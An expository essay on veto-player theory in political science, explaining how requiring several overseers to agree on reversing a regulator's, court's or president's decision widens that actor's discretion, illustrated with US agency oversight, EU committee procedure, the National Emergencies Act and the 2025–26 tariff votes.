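# Veto players and the Pareto set: why requiring agreement among overseers can widen an agent's room to act

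## The argument and the terms it needs

Regulators, courts and central banks make decisions that other bodies can undo, but often only by acting together. To overturn a federal agency's rule by statute in the United States, the House, the Senate and the president ordinarily have to agree on a replacement. Political scientists call actors whose agreement is required veto players, and since the 1980s they have used game theory to study how the need for agreement affects the decision-maker under review. They have found that when every overseer must consent to a reversal, adding another overseer can give the decision-maker more room to act and can never give it less, which is in tension with the usual case for checks and balances.

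### Two overseers on a line

For example, a regulator might set how strict a safety rule is on a scale from 0 to 100. The regulator wants 90. One overseer wants 30 and another wants 60, and they can reverse the regulator only if both agree on a replacement. The regulator sets the rule at 60, and it stays there. The overseer at 60 has what it wants, so it refuses every change. The overseer at 30 wants to lower the rule but cannot do so alone.

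The highest rule the regulator can keep in place is 60. If it tries 61, both overseers would rather have anything between 59 and 61, such as 60, so they agree to change the rule. Trying 90 may turn out much worse for the regulator. The overseer at 60 is equally far from 30 and 90, so it prefers anything between them to 90. If the overseer at 30 gets to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can propose 31, and the other will accept.

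Without the overseer at 60, the overseer at 30 acts alone and changes any rule the regulator sets to 30. Adding the overseer at 60 therefore moves the outcome 30 points in the regulator's favor, even though that overseer, acting alone, would cut the rule from 90 to 60.

A decision can also survive when neither overseer is content with it. If the regulator had chosen 45, the overseer at 30 would want less and the overseer at 60 would want more. But any cut hurts the overseer at 60 and any rise hurts the overseer at 30, so 45 stands. The same is true of every point from 30 to 60 and of no point outside that range.

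### The terms

The regulator in this example is the *agent*, the person or body that makes the decision under review. Those with a say in reviewing the decision are the agent's *overseers*. Most of the literature uses the word "principals" instead. *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action Problems* (Napolio 2025), a study of why US agencies issue rules jointly, uses both words interchangeably.

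*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a *veto player* as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. Both overseers in the example are veto players. An overseer that could only hold hearings and complain would not be a veto player.

The *status quo* is the outcome that stands unless the veto players agree to change it. In ordinary lawmaking, that is usually the old law. In oversight, it is the agent's own decision, once the agent has made it, and much of the argument depends on this difference. The regulator at 60 can stay there as long as the overseers fail to agree on something else, even if none of them approves of 60. Tsebelis (2002) notes in *Veto Players* that "default outcome" would be more exact, though the two usually coincide.

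Each actor's favourite outcome is its *ideal point*, which is 30 for one overseer, 60 for the other and 90 for the regulator. *Euclidean preferences* means that an actor prefers whichever outcome is nearer to its ideal point, so the overseer at 60 is indifferent between 50 and 70. Real legislators may well mind a budget that is ten per cent too high more than one that is ten per cent too low. Tsebelis grants this in a note to *Decision Making in Political Systems*, but answers that such complications would make the presentation less simple without changing its logic. That seems right on a single line, because the safe stretch from 30 to 60 requires only that each overseer likes an outcome less the further it lies from the ideal point on either side. The stronger assumption, that an overseer dislikes equal distances on either side equally, matters for working out what happens to an agent that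 overreaches.

The *winset* of a status quo is the set of outcomes that those with the power to change it jointly prefer to it. With the two overseers at 30 and 60, the winset of 61 runs from 59 to 61, and the winset of 90 runs from 30 to 90, excluding the end points in both cases. The winset of 45 is empty, which is why 45 is safe.

The *Pareto set* contains the outcomes that cannot be changed without making at least one overseer worse off. Here it runs from 30 to 60. It depends only on the overseers' preferences, so the regulator's wish for 90 does not affect it.

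The *core* contains the outcomes that nobody can overturn under a given decision rule, meaning those with empty winsets. If every overseer must agree to a reversal, the core and the Pareto set are the same, but under other rules they can differ. If a third overseer sits at 50 and any two of the three can reverse the regulator, the Pareto set still runs from 30 to 60, but the core shrinks to the single point 50, because two overseers can always agree to move any other outcome towards it.

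*Discretion*, finally, is the set of outcomes the agent can choose without being reversed. In the two-overseer case it is again the stretch from 30 to 60. This sense of the word is narrow, since a regulator that wanted 45 would have the same discretion as the one that wanted 90, even though only the first could get the outcome it wanted. Caughey and colleagues (2009) point out that in formal models an agency's autonomy means discretion over part of the policy space, while in historical case studies it also includes the agency's reputation, its networks and its ability to change what other actors want. The veto player argument concerns only autonomy in the formal sense.

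### What the basic model assumes

The agent moves first. In Napolio's account of a US agency, the agency issues a policy, a member of Congress introduces a bill to revise it, and the bill goes to one committee in each chamber. If either committee kills the bill, the agency's policy remains in force. If the policy instead needed both committees' approval before taking effect, either committee could block it, and the extra veto would work against the agency.

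The argument also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The regulator that stops at 60 has to know that the more favourable overseer sits at 60. If that overseer is really at 50, the regulator has gone too far, because both overseers prefer anything between 40 and 60 to its choice. An agent with full knowledge never makes this mistake. It goes no further than the edge of its discretion, so it has no reason to provoke a reversal. This makes the argument harder to test, because counting reversals can't distinguish a regulator that a lone overseer keeps at 30 from one that sits at its own ideal point of 45 when neither has ever been reversed.

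The third assumption, that reversal takes no time, votes or attention, is plainly false. If a lone overseer at 30 acts only when it stands to gain more than five points, the regulator can hold 35. Napolio describes another obstacle in the US Congress, where investigating an agency is expensive and every member can use the findings, so each committee has a reason to wait for another to do the work. Such obstacles give the agent more room, so the basic model will tend to understate that room.

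Some further assumptions get less attention. The overseers' preferences stay fixed, and they can respond only by reversing the agent's decision, not by cutting its budget, dismissing its head or binding it with procedures. They also treat the decision in isolation from everything else they disagree about, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. The overseer at 30 might win the other's consent to 40 by giving way on an unrelated matter, and then 60 would no longer be safe from reversal. Tsebelis accepts that such bargains happen but excludes them, arguing that they would make almost any outcome acceptable to somebody and systematic analysis impossible. Excluding them is reasonable in a theory, but an agent that relies on the theory could still be reversed through such a bargain.

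### Where the argument came from

In the 1980s scholars of American government disagreed about who, if anyone, controlled the federal agencies. Some argued that nobody did. Before arguing against this view in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran summarised the evidence for it: Congress held few oversight hearings, paid only perfunctory attention to agency appointments and budgets, and had many members who knew little about what the agencies did.

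This evidence is ambiguous because a legislature in full control might look just as idle. If an agency fears punishment enough to do as Congress wishes, Congress has nothing to investigate. Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, therefore looked at decisions instead of hearings. They tested a model of congressional control against one of agency independence, using the Federal Trade Commission's then-recent behaviour, and found systematic congressional influence. Others, notably Terry Moe, gave the president the central role, citing the power to appoint agency heads and the budget office's review of what agencies do.

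Kim (2005), in *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process*, finds a common weakness in the empirical work of this period. Some studies paired an agency with only one of its overseers. Others included several overseers but added up their influences as though each acted on the agency independently. Neither approach accounts for one overseer's ability to block another, which protects the regulator in the example.

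The tools for analyzing blocking came from work on constitutions. Hammond and Miller (1987), in *The Core of the Constitution*, used the core to show that two legislative chambers and an executive veto tend to make policy stable. They studied legislation, but a policy that the chambers and the president cannot agree to change is just as stable if an agency set it.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, turned to agencies, starting from the elaborate new procedures that Congress imposed on the Environmental Protection Agency in 1977. They argue that legislators and the president each have a reason to push an agency away from the bargain they struck when they passed the law, and that administrative procedure is an agreement made in advance to limit such opportunism. *The Political Economy of Law*, which they later wrote under the joint name McNollgast,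 places this work in a wider movement that began in the 1980s to study public law with sequential game theory, in which the order of moves matters.

*Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (Hammond and Knott 1996) puts four rival accounts of control into one model: presidential power, congressional dominance, legal constraints and bureaucratic autonomy. The model has two policy dimensions and includes congressional committees, the full chambers and the president. According to Tsebelis's summary of an earlier version, the paper argued that the core grows with multiple principals and that bureaucrats can pick any point inside it without fear of reversal.

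The two-overseer example shows how one model can accommodate claims that look incompatible. Consider three cases with identical institutions, in which Congress's ideal point is 30, the president's is 60, and only the agency's differs. An agency that wants 90 settles at 60, and an observer who compares its policy with the two overseers' ideal points will conclude that the president is in charge. An agency that wants 10 settles at 30, and Congress appears to dominate. An agency that wants 45 gets 45 and appears to be under neither's control.

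Suppose a new president wants 70. The agency that wants 90 moves to 70, while the other two stay where they were. A study of the first agency would find strong presidential influence, a study of either of the others would find none, and both would be correct about the agency they studied. A finding of control at one agency is therefore poor evidence about the next. I would not read this as proof that the participants in the 1980s dispute were all right, since the model could equally well be wrong about how agencies behave.

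Tsebelis extended the reasoning beyond the United States. His 1995 article counted as veto players both the institutions that a constitution names and the parties whose support a coalition government needs, which made Italy and the United States comparable. Hammond and Knott studied when the winset is empty, while Tsebelis studied how large it is. The difference matters to an agent because a policy at 61 has a very small winset, and so is stable in Tsebelis's sense, but the overseers will still move it.

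*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) applies the argument to courts most plainly. When a court interprets a statute, the legislature can overrule it by changing the law, but only if the veto players agree. The court can therefore choose any interpretation within their Pareto set "without any fear of being overruled". Tsebelis's 2002 book combines the argument with tests on legislation, budgets, governments, judges and bureaucrats. He claims little originality for the book, since he finds the importance of veto players already in Montesquieu and Madison, and sees its value in the synthesis.

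## Establish who must agree, and whether to approve or to reverse

Whether an extra overseer helps or hurts an agent depends on what happens when the overseers fail to agree. In the examples so far, the agent's decision stands unless they agree to replace it. Under many other oversight rules, the old policy stands unless they agree to the agent's decision. An overseer who can stop the agent's decision from taking effect has a *veto over approval*, which narrows the agent's room to act. An overseer who can stop the others from undoing a decision that has taken effect has a *veto over reversal*, which widens it.

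### One regulator under different rules

The regulator still wants 90 and its overseers still want 30 and 60, but now a rule of 50 is already in force. If both overseers must approve any change, the regulator can't change the rule. The overseer at 60 accepts anything from 50 to 70, because nothing in that range is further from 60 than the existing rule. The overseer at 30 accepts anything from 10 to 50, so only 50 is acceptable to both. (Here and below, an indifferent overseer sides with the regulator.) If only the overseer at 60 had to approve, the regulator could get 70, which is 20 points closer to what it wants.

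If the regulator acts first and both overseers must agree to replace its rule, it gets 60, as before. The old rule of 50 no longer matters, because it doesn't return if the overseers fail to agree.

Some overseers can cancel the agent's decision, which restores the old policy, but cannot write a replacement. If either overseer may cancel a decision alone, the regulator again ends up at 50, since the overseer at 30 cancels anything higher than 50 and the overseer at 60 cancels anything lower. Requiring everyone to approve has the same effect as letting anyone cancel, because under both rules the regulator's decision survives only if every overseer likes it at least as much as 50.

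If both overseers must agree to cancel the regulator's rule, it survives as long as one of them supports it. The overseer at 60 likes anything up to 70 at least as much as the old rule, so the regulator gets 70. That is ten points more than it gets when the overseers can write a replacement, because here they can only cancel the rule and cannot settle on 60.

The highest rule the regulator can obtain in each case is:

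| What the overseers can do | Only the overseer at 30 has a say | Only the overseer at 60 has a say | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a change from 50 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Cancel the decision and restore 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Replace the decision with anything they like | 30 | 60 | 60 |

The regulator gets the worse of the two results it would get under each overseer alone if both overseers must agree to approve its decision, and the better one if both must agree to cancel or replace it.

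Each overseer has a set of outcomes that it likes at least as much as the old policy, here 10 to 50 for one and 50 to 70 for the other. An agent that needs every overseer's approval can choose only from the intersection of these sets, which never grows when an overseer is added. If all the overseers must agree to cancel the agent's decision, the agent can choose from the union, which never shrinks when an overseer is added. If the overseers can write a replacement, the agent can choose from their Pareto set, which also never shrinks when another overseer's consent becomes necessary.

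Requiring every overseer to approve a decision and allowing any overseer to cancel it are equivalent in theory, but the cancellation rule is a weaker check in practice. An overseer that is busy or badly informed may do nothing, which blocks the decision under the approval rule but lets it through under the cancellation rule. Cancelling also takes time, and some decisions are hard to undo.

### A vote held beforehand can still be a vote on reversal

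Whether a veto is a power to approve or to reverse doesn't depend on whether it comes before or after the agent acts, as the European Union's committee procedure shows. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, wants to adopt detailed measures under an EU law, it often has to put a draft to a committee of officials from the member governments. Under the examination procedure in Regulation 182/2011, a qualified majority in favour obliges the Commission to adopt the draft, and a qualified majority against stops it. A qualified majority needs at least 55 per cent of the governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

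The governments often reach neither majority, and the committee then delivers "no opinion". The Commission may usually adopt the draft anyway. For some subjects, including the protection of human health, it must first change the draft or take it to an appeal committee, where the governments vote again under the same majority rules. If the appeal committee also delivers no opinion, the Commission may adopt the draft.

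In 2023 the Commission proposed to renew the EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate for ten years. The governments reached no qualified majority for or against the proposal in October, or in the appeal committee in November, and the Commission then renewed the approval as proposed. Although the governments voted before the decision, they were in effect voting on whether to reverse it, because opponents needed a qualified majority against the Commission and abstentions made that harder to reach. If the Commission had needed a qualified majority in favour, the same votes would have stopped the renewal.

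The Commission has also faced both kinds of veto at once. Tsebelis and Garrett (2001), in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, describe the years from 1958 to 1987, when new EU laws in practice needed every government's consent. Any government could block a proposal, so the Commission had little power in drafting laws. But any government could also block a new law correcting the Commission, which gave it potentially wide discretion in carrying out existing laws. The governments passed few laws, however, so the Commission had little to carry out. An agent that needs approval to get a task may therefore benefit little from vetoes that would protect it afterward.

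### Counting those who must agree

Once it is clear what happens if the parties fail to agree, the analyst lists whose agreement counts. Tsebelis does this in three steps. The analyst starts with the institutions whose consent the constitution requires, such as a president or a legislative chamber. If the same parties always make up the majority in one of these institutions, the analyst lists those parties instead. Finally, the analyst drops any veto player whose ideal point lies within the Pareto set of the others, because it makes no difference. Tsebelis calls this *absorption*.

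In Germany, for example, the count starts with the two parties that typically form a majority in the lower house, and adds a third if the upper house cannot pass a bill without it. In the United States, party majorities are too loose for the second step, so the House, the Senate and the president remain as three veto players. Their positions move closer when one party controls all three, but they still count as separate veto players.

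The number of veto players depends on the procedure as well as the country. When President Mitterrand of France faced a parliament with a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its government's ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. If the president had come from the majority's party, the choice between an ordinance and a law would have made little difference, because the other veto players would have absorbed his veto.

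Formal rules can also understate how many people must agree. The US Senate passes bills by simple majority, but Tsebelis points out that 41 senators can block a vote on most bills by filibuster, since ending debate takes 60 votes. A reversal by ordinary statute therefore usually needs some support from the minority party.

For oversight, the list should contain everyone who must agree to *reverse* the agent's decision or, if the rule requires approval, everyone who must approve it. The list may include the agent. An agent that can veto a reversal can keep any decision it likes, unless the others can bypass its veto.

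### How much the count leaves to the analyst

Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, accepts that actors use vetoes to get what they want but finds this almost too obvious to be worth testing. The hard part is deciding who the veto players are, what they want, and whether one is equivalent to another. An analyst with enough freedom over these choices can make a veto player explanation fit nearly any outcome.

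One of Ganghof's examples is Giuliano Bonoli's study of pension reform. The British government, which should have been a single veto player, made significant concessions on its reform plan. Bonoli preserved the explanation by splitting the executive into separate players. Perhaps they really were separate, but ministers may equally have changed their minds about how much the reform would hurt them. Studies that compare many countries have a similar problem. Published indices include from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries differently, so a researcher who tries several is likely to find one that correlates with the outcome being studied.

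Measuring preferences is harder still. Tsebelis tested the theory on European labour laws, using experts' placements of parties on a left-right scale, and found that the most divided governments passed about one law fewer than single-party governments. Ganghof notes that the result loses statistical significance without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. More fundamentally, a negative result would not have counted against the theory, because researchers would have blamed the crude scale. Ganghof would therefore call it a coherent framework rather than a testable theory.

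The absorption step can also go wrong because politicians may appoint judges who share their broad aims, and an analyst might then drop the court as redundant. In Germany, parties and judges both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. The parties weigh this principle against budgets and elections and nearly always end up favouring unequal rates, but the constitutional court does not face those pressures. It turned out to be a crucial veto player on tax policy.

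Ganghof also doubts that actors accept every change that brings policy even slightly closer to their ideal. An opposition party may refuse a modest improvement if the government would get the credit. Ganghof expresses this as a *sacrifice ratio*, the greatest distance from its ideal point that an actor will accept in a new policy, divided by the status quo's distance from that point. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of one. With a ratio of 0.6, an overseer at 60 that faces an existing rule of 50 accepts only policies within six points of 60, so a regulator that needs only this overseer's approval gets 66 instead of 70.

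The same reluctance to cooperate that makes approval harder to get helps the regulator under a reversal rule, because it also makes reversal harder. Suppose the overseers at 30 and 60 both have a ratio of 0.6 and must agree on a replacement. If the regulator chooses 70, the overseer at 60 accepts nothing below 54 and the overseer at 30 accepts nothing above 54. No replacement is strictly better for both, so the regulator keeps 70. Without this reluctance, it could keep nothing higher than 60.

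Part of the criticism can be answered. For a particular agency or official, the law usually states who can undo a decision and by what majority, so identifying the veto players is easier than in a comparison of twenty parliaments. An analyst can also tell whether an extra veto over reversal widens or narrows the agent's room to act without measuring anyone's preferences. The size of the effect does depend on preferences, so Ganghof's objection still applies to it. Ganghof proposes stating a theory of what the actors want before coding them, which at least makes it harder to adjust the count of veto players to fit the result.

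### The National Emergencies Act

In the United States, a president who declares a national emergency gains powers that statutes grant only during an emergency. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to regain some control over these declarations. A Senate committee had begun studying the effects of ending an emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 and found three others still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025).

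The act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. The president was thus an agent with two overseers, the House and the Senate, who both had to agree to cancel an emergency. An emergency was safe from cancellation only if a majority in at least one chamber preferred to keep it.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against such "legislative vetoes", holding that Congress can take this sort of action only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The provision in that case let either chamber, acting alone, cancel the attorney general's decision to let a deportable immigrant stay. This "anyone may cancel" rule amounted to requiring both chambers to approve the decision.

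Congress amended the emergencies act in 1985 to comply. Under the amended text in the U.S. Code, an emergency ends if "there is enacted into law a joint resolution terminating the emergency". A joint resolution needs the president's signature, so a reversal now requires the president's agreement as well as that of Congress, unless two-thirds of the votes in each chamber override a veto.

Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, argued that it made little practical difference. If Congress wanted to end an emergency and the president did not, he said, they would reach the same impasse whichever form the resolution took. That may have been true after *Chadha*, since a president could have ignored a concurrent resolution. But the amended rule differs greatly from the 1976 design, which let majorities in both chambers end an emergency. Now, if every member votes, 146 of the 435 representatives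 or 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going by sustaining the president's veto.

The act does contain a kind of approval rule, because an emergency lapses after a year unless it is renewed, but the president is the one who renews it.

Trump's emergency at the southern border, which he declared in February 2019 to build a wall, put the new rule to the test. Congress voted to end it twice in one year:

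| Resolution | House | Senate | Attempt to override the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | House, 248–181: 38 votes short |
| September–October 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Senate, 53–36: 7 votes short |

Under the 1976 rule, the same votes would have ended the emergency in March. The Supreme Court never ruled on the merits of the lawsuits over the wall, and the emergency lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021.

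The Congressional Research Service counted 16 resolutions to end emergencies introduced by February 2025. Only one became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, and Biden signed it. Congress had therefore never used the National Emergencies Act to end an emergency over a president's veto.

### The tariff votes and the courts

In 2025 Trump declared further emergencies, over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used them to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Congress can end these emergencies by the same procedure. In April the Senate voted 51–48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, but a resolution against the global tariffs failed on a tie later that month (Roll Call, *Senate rejects resolution to stop tariffs in tie vote*, 2025). In the autumn the Senate passed three resolutions, on Brazil (52–48), Canada (50–46) and the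 global tariffs (51–47), according to Senator Murkowski's office (*Murkowski seeks to reassert congressional power over foreign trade and tariffs*).

The House did not vote on the tariffs in 2025. The emergencies act gives a committee 15 calendar days to deal with a resolution, after which any member can try to force it to the floor. The Congressional Record lists House rules from April and September 2025 that suspended the counting of calendar days for resolutions against the tariffs. Democratic majorities did something similar in 2021, when they switched off the fast procedure for resolutions against the COVID-19 emergency. A count of veto players that lists only "the House" omits the majority party's leaders, who can protect the president's decision without winning a vote on it, as long as their members vote together on procedure.

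The arrangement broke down in February 2026, when three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat an extension of the ban. The next day, the House voted 219–211 to end the Canada emergency. Six Republicans supported the resolution and one Democrat opposed it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* put the chance of overriding the expected veto "between zero and nil". With the same votes, an override would have fallen 68 short.

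These votes are uncertain evidence of what members wanted, which is Ganghof's measurement problem again. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that many House Republicans who privately disliked the tariffs voted to keep them because a veto made the vote look pointless. *Trump tariffs on Canada slapped down in 219-211 bipartisan vote* (Mascaro and Freking, 2026) reports that Trump also threatened electoral consequences for any Republican who voted against tariffs. A month earlier, the House had failed to override vetoes of two domestic bills that it had passed by more than two-thirds, because many Republicans switched sides. If members side with the president once he has vetoed a bill, a count based on their earlier votes will understate his room to act.

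Majorities in both chambers had failed to reverse the tariffs, but the Supreme Court could act without anyone else's agreement. On 20 February 2026, nine days after the House vote, it held 6–3 that the 1977 act does not authorize tariffs, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*. The Court's power is narrower than that of the overseers in the example, though, because it could strike the tariffs down only as unlawful and could not set a rate it preferred.

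Trump responded with a 10 per cent global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 and said he would raise it to 15 per cent. Tariffs under this section expire after 150 days unless Congress votes to extend them (Bloomberg Government, *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress's Problem*, 2026). Congress's veto therefore applied to continuing the tariff rather than to reversing it. The Senate's 51–47 vote against the earlier global tariffs had not ended them, but the same 51 senators could now end the new one by declining to extend it. A bill in Congress would apply a similar rule to emergencies in general.

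The president also had tariff powers outside Section 122. *Can a Democratic Congress Limit Trump's Tariffs?* (Mann, 2026) reported in November 2026 that duties of 10 per cent were in force under Section 301 of the same act, which requires no vote of Congress. Democrats still lacked the two-thirds needed to override a veto. If an agent can choose among several legal powers, requiring approval for one may lead it to use another.

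### When the agent does not know what the overseer will approve

An agent that needs approval also has to guess what the overseer will accept. The regulator could get 70 from the overseer at 60 only because it knew that overseer's exact position, and the result left the overseer no better off than the old rule of 50 did. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, by Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), examines what the agent should do without this knowledge. The agent can offer a menu of policies instead of a single proposal, and the overseer picks one or keeps the old policy.

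Suppose the regulator wants 90, the old rule is 50, and a single overseer's ideal point lies somewhere between the two. The regulator thinks the ideal point is more likely to be near 50, with the probability falling linearly to zero at 90. It wants the highest rule it can get on average. If it offers only 90, the overseer accepts when its ideal point is above 70, which happens one time in four, and the average result is 60. The best single offer is about 77, which the overseer accepts four times in nine, for an average just under 62. But if the regulator lets the overseer choose any rule from 50 to 90, the overseer picks its own ideal point, and the average rises to about 63.

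The regulator does best here by giving the overseer exactly what it wants. Kartik and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the overseer's ideal point is less likely to be at a given position the closer that position is to the agent's ideal point, even if the agent is averse to risk. Even a seemingly generous compromise risks a veto, and where vetoes are likely, avoiding them matters more than the extra points the agent might have won.

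If the probability rises towards 90 instead, the regulator should offer only 90. The overseer accepts this three times in four, which gives an average of 80, compared with about 77 from the full menu. Between these two cases, the best menu often runs from some minimum up to the agent's ideal point. The agent should set this minimum lower if it is more averse to risk, and higher if it expects the overseer to share its views. A sympathetic overseer may therefore get less choice than a hostile one.

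The result covers an agent that needs the approval of one overseer, and it would not carry over directly to an agent that has to satisfy two chambers. It also requires that the agent can commit to a menu. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a bill that authorizes spending up to some limit. Congress proposes the bill, and the president, who controls the agencies that spend the money, chooses the amount.

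## Work out the agent's discretion on a single issue

To find the agent's discretion on one issue, the analyst first lists everyone who must agree to replace the agent's decision. The analyst then orders these overseers' ideal points from lowest to highest as x1, x2 and so on up to xn, where n is the number of overseers. If all of them must agree to a reversal, the agent's discretion is the interval from x1 to xn, including both ends.

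The agent then chooses the point in this interval nearest to its own ideal point. With overseers at 30, 42, 55 and 60, the interval runs from 30 to 60, so a regulator that wants 90 sets the rule at 60. The overseers at 42 and 55 lie between the outer two, so small changes in their positions would not change the result.

### Why the interval ends where it does

Suppose the agent's decision lies between x1 and xn. The lowest overseer refuses any increase because it moves the outcome further from x1, and the highest overseer refuses any decrease because it moves the outcome further from xn. Every replacement on a single line is either an increase or a decrease, so the decision stands.

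Suppose the decision lies above xn. No overseer's ideal point is higher than xn, so moving the decision down to xn brings it closer to all of their ideal points, and they all agree to the move. If the decision lies below x1, they all agree to move it up to x1 for the same reason. The overseers therefore leave a decision in place only if it lies in the interval from x1 to xn.

The proof assumes only that overseers have single-peaked preferences, as Miller (2014) calls them in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. This means that if two outcomes are on the same side of an overseer's ideal point, the overseer prefers the closer one.

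### Why going further does not pay

If a regulator that wants 90 sets the rule at 70, hoping the overseers will compromise at 65, they have no reason to stop there, because they all prefer 60 to 65.

The highest overseer limits how far they can push the rule down. If the agent chooses an outcome d above that overseer's ideal point, xn, the overseer accepts only replacements closer to xn than d is. With Euclidean preferences, these lie between 2xn − d and d. The other overseers are further from d and accept everything in that range, so the range is the winset of d. Miller describes its far end as the reflection of d through the nearest ideal point. For a rule of 70 and a highest overseer at 60, the reflection is 50.

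Which replacement they adopt depends on who proposes it. In Tsebelis's account of agenda control, an actor that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer picks the outcome it likes best among those the others will accept. With overseers at 30, 45 and 60, this gives the following results, rounded to the edge of what the others accept:

| The regulator sets | All overseers prefer anything between | Result if the overseer at 60 proposes | Result if the overseer at 45 proposes | Result if the overseer at 30 proposes |
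|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | (nothing) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 65 | 55 and 65 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| 70 | 50 and 70 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 40 and 80 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| 90 | 30 and 90 | 60 | 45 | 30 |

No overseer wants a rule above 60, so none will propose one. If the regulator sets a rule above 60, the best result it can get is 60, which it could have had anyway. If the overseer at 30 makes the proposal, the final rule falls one point below 60 for each point the regulator went above it, until the rule reaches 30.

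The size of the agent's loss from overreaching depends on the assumption of Euclidean preferences. If the overseer at 60 instead minds each point of excess strictness twice as much as each point of laxity, it finds 70 as bad as 40. The overseer at 30 can then answer a rule of 70 by bringing it down to 40 instead of 50, so overreaching hurts the agent even more.

### When fewer votes are enough

Many groups of overseers can reverse a decision without unanimity. To find the highest rule they would not cut, the analyst counts upward from x1 until there are enough votes for a reversal, since the overseers with the lowest ideal points are the easiest to recruit for a cut. The overseer whose vote completes the count is a *pivot*, and that overseer's ideal point is the highest safe rule. Counting down from xn in the same way gives the other pivot and the lowest safe rule. The agent can keep any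 rule from the lowest safe one to the highest. If some overseers have more votes than others, the analyst counts votes instead of overseers.

If each of the n overseers has one vote and a reversal needs q votes, where q is more than half of n, the agent's discretion runs from the (n − q + 1)th ideal point to the qth. Miller proves this for any number of voters. If the decision is above the qth ideal point, the q lowest overseers all gain from moving it down to that point, and they have enough votes to do so. If it is at or below the qth ideal point, at most q − 1 overseers want it lower, so they can't reverse it. The same reasoning from the top gives the lower end. When q equals n, the range is again the interval from x1 to xn.

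Requiring q to be more than half rules out decision rules that let rival groups reverse each other's decisions. If any three of seven overseers could replace a decision, the three with the lowest ideal points could move it down and the three with the highest could move it back up, and with seven different ideal points no outcome would be stable.

Tsebelis and Garrett apply this to seven imaginary governments in the Council, the body in which the EU's member governments vote on laws. They line the governments up from the one that wants the least European integration to the one that wants the most. The Commission or the EU's Court of Justice moves first, by carrying out or interpreting a law, and the Council can respond with a new law. If the governments' ideal points are simply 1 to 7, and the Commission wants more integration than any of them, the results are:

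| Votes needed for a new law | Outcomes the Council cannot overturn | What the Commission chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 only | 4 |

Tsebelis and Garrett use five of seven to approximate the qualified majority of the time, which was 62 of 87 weighted votes. With a simple majority the Commission has no discretion at all, because the government in the middle and three others will always vote to restore point 4. (If the number of overseers is even, a simple majority leaves a small gap between the two in the middle.)

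More than one line of this table may apply to the same court. Governments can correct the Court's reading of an ordinary EU law by passing another law, but they can correct its reading of the treaties only by amending them, which takes unanimity. If ordinary laws need five votes, a court that wants an outcome of 7 can get only 5 by interpreting a law but can get 7 by interpreting a treaty. It therefore has a reason to base its decision on the treaty if it plausibly can.

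Because the governments in the example are evenly spaced, each additional vote required gives the agent the same amount of extra room. Real overseers are rarely spaced so evenly. Suppose the seven governments were at 10, 20, 40, 50, 55, 60 and 95, and the Commission wanted 100. It would get 95 under unanimity, 60 if six votes were enough, 55 with five and 50 with four. Moving from four votes to unanimity would gain the Commission 45 points, 35 of them from needing the agreement of the government at 95.

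The formula also assumes that any overseer can put a replacement to the vote. If only government 6 could make proposals, the Commission could choose 6 even under the five-vote rule, because government 6 would never propose to change it. An overseer with the sole right to propose is itself a veto player, so the analyst has to count it separately from the vote.

### Vetoes, overrides and the gridlock interval

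In the United States, the number of votes needed for a reversal depends on whether the president vetoes it. Krehbiel built a theory of American lawmaking on this fact in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), arguing that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that gives the bill a simple majority.

Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* sets out the model in four steps. The legislator in the middle proposes a bill or leaves policy alone. The member whose vote would complete a three-fifths majority decides whether to end debate. The president signs the bill or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes. The *gridlock interval* is the range of existing policies that no bill can change under this procedure. If an agency has set the existing policy, the gridlock interval is the agency's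 discretion.

Suppose a single chamber has 100 senators with ideal points at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so the pivots are at 41 and 60. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes, so the pivots are at 34 and 67. *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller 2017) uses the override pivots to represent the whole legislature in override decisions.

Suppose the president's ideal point is 80 and an agency has set a rule at 65. Sixty senators would vote to lower it, but the president would veto the cut, and the senator at 67 would help sustain the veto. If the agency had chosen 70 instead, the senator at 67 would have voted to override, and Congress could have lowered the rule. The agency can therefore go as high as 67. It can go as low as 41 because, although the president would sign an increase from there, its supporters would lack the 60 votes to end debate.

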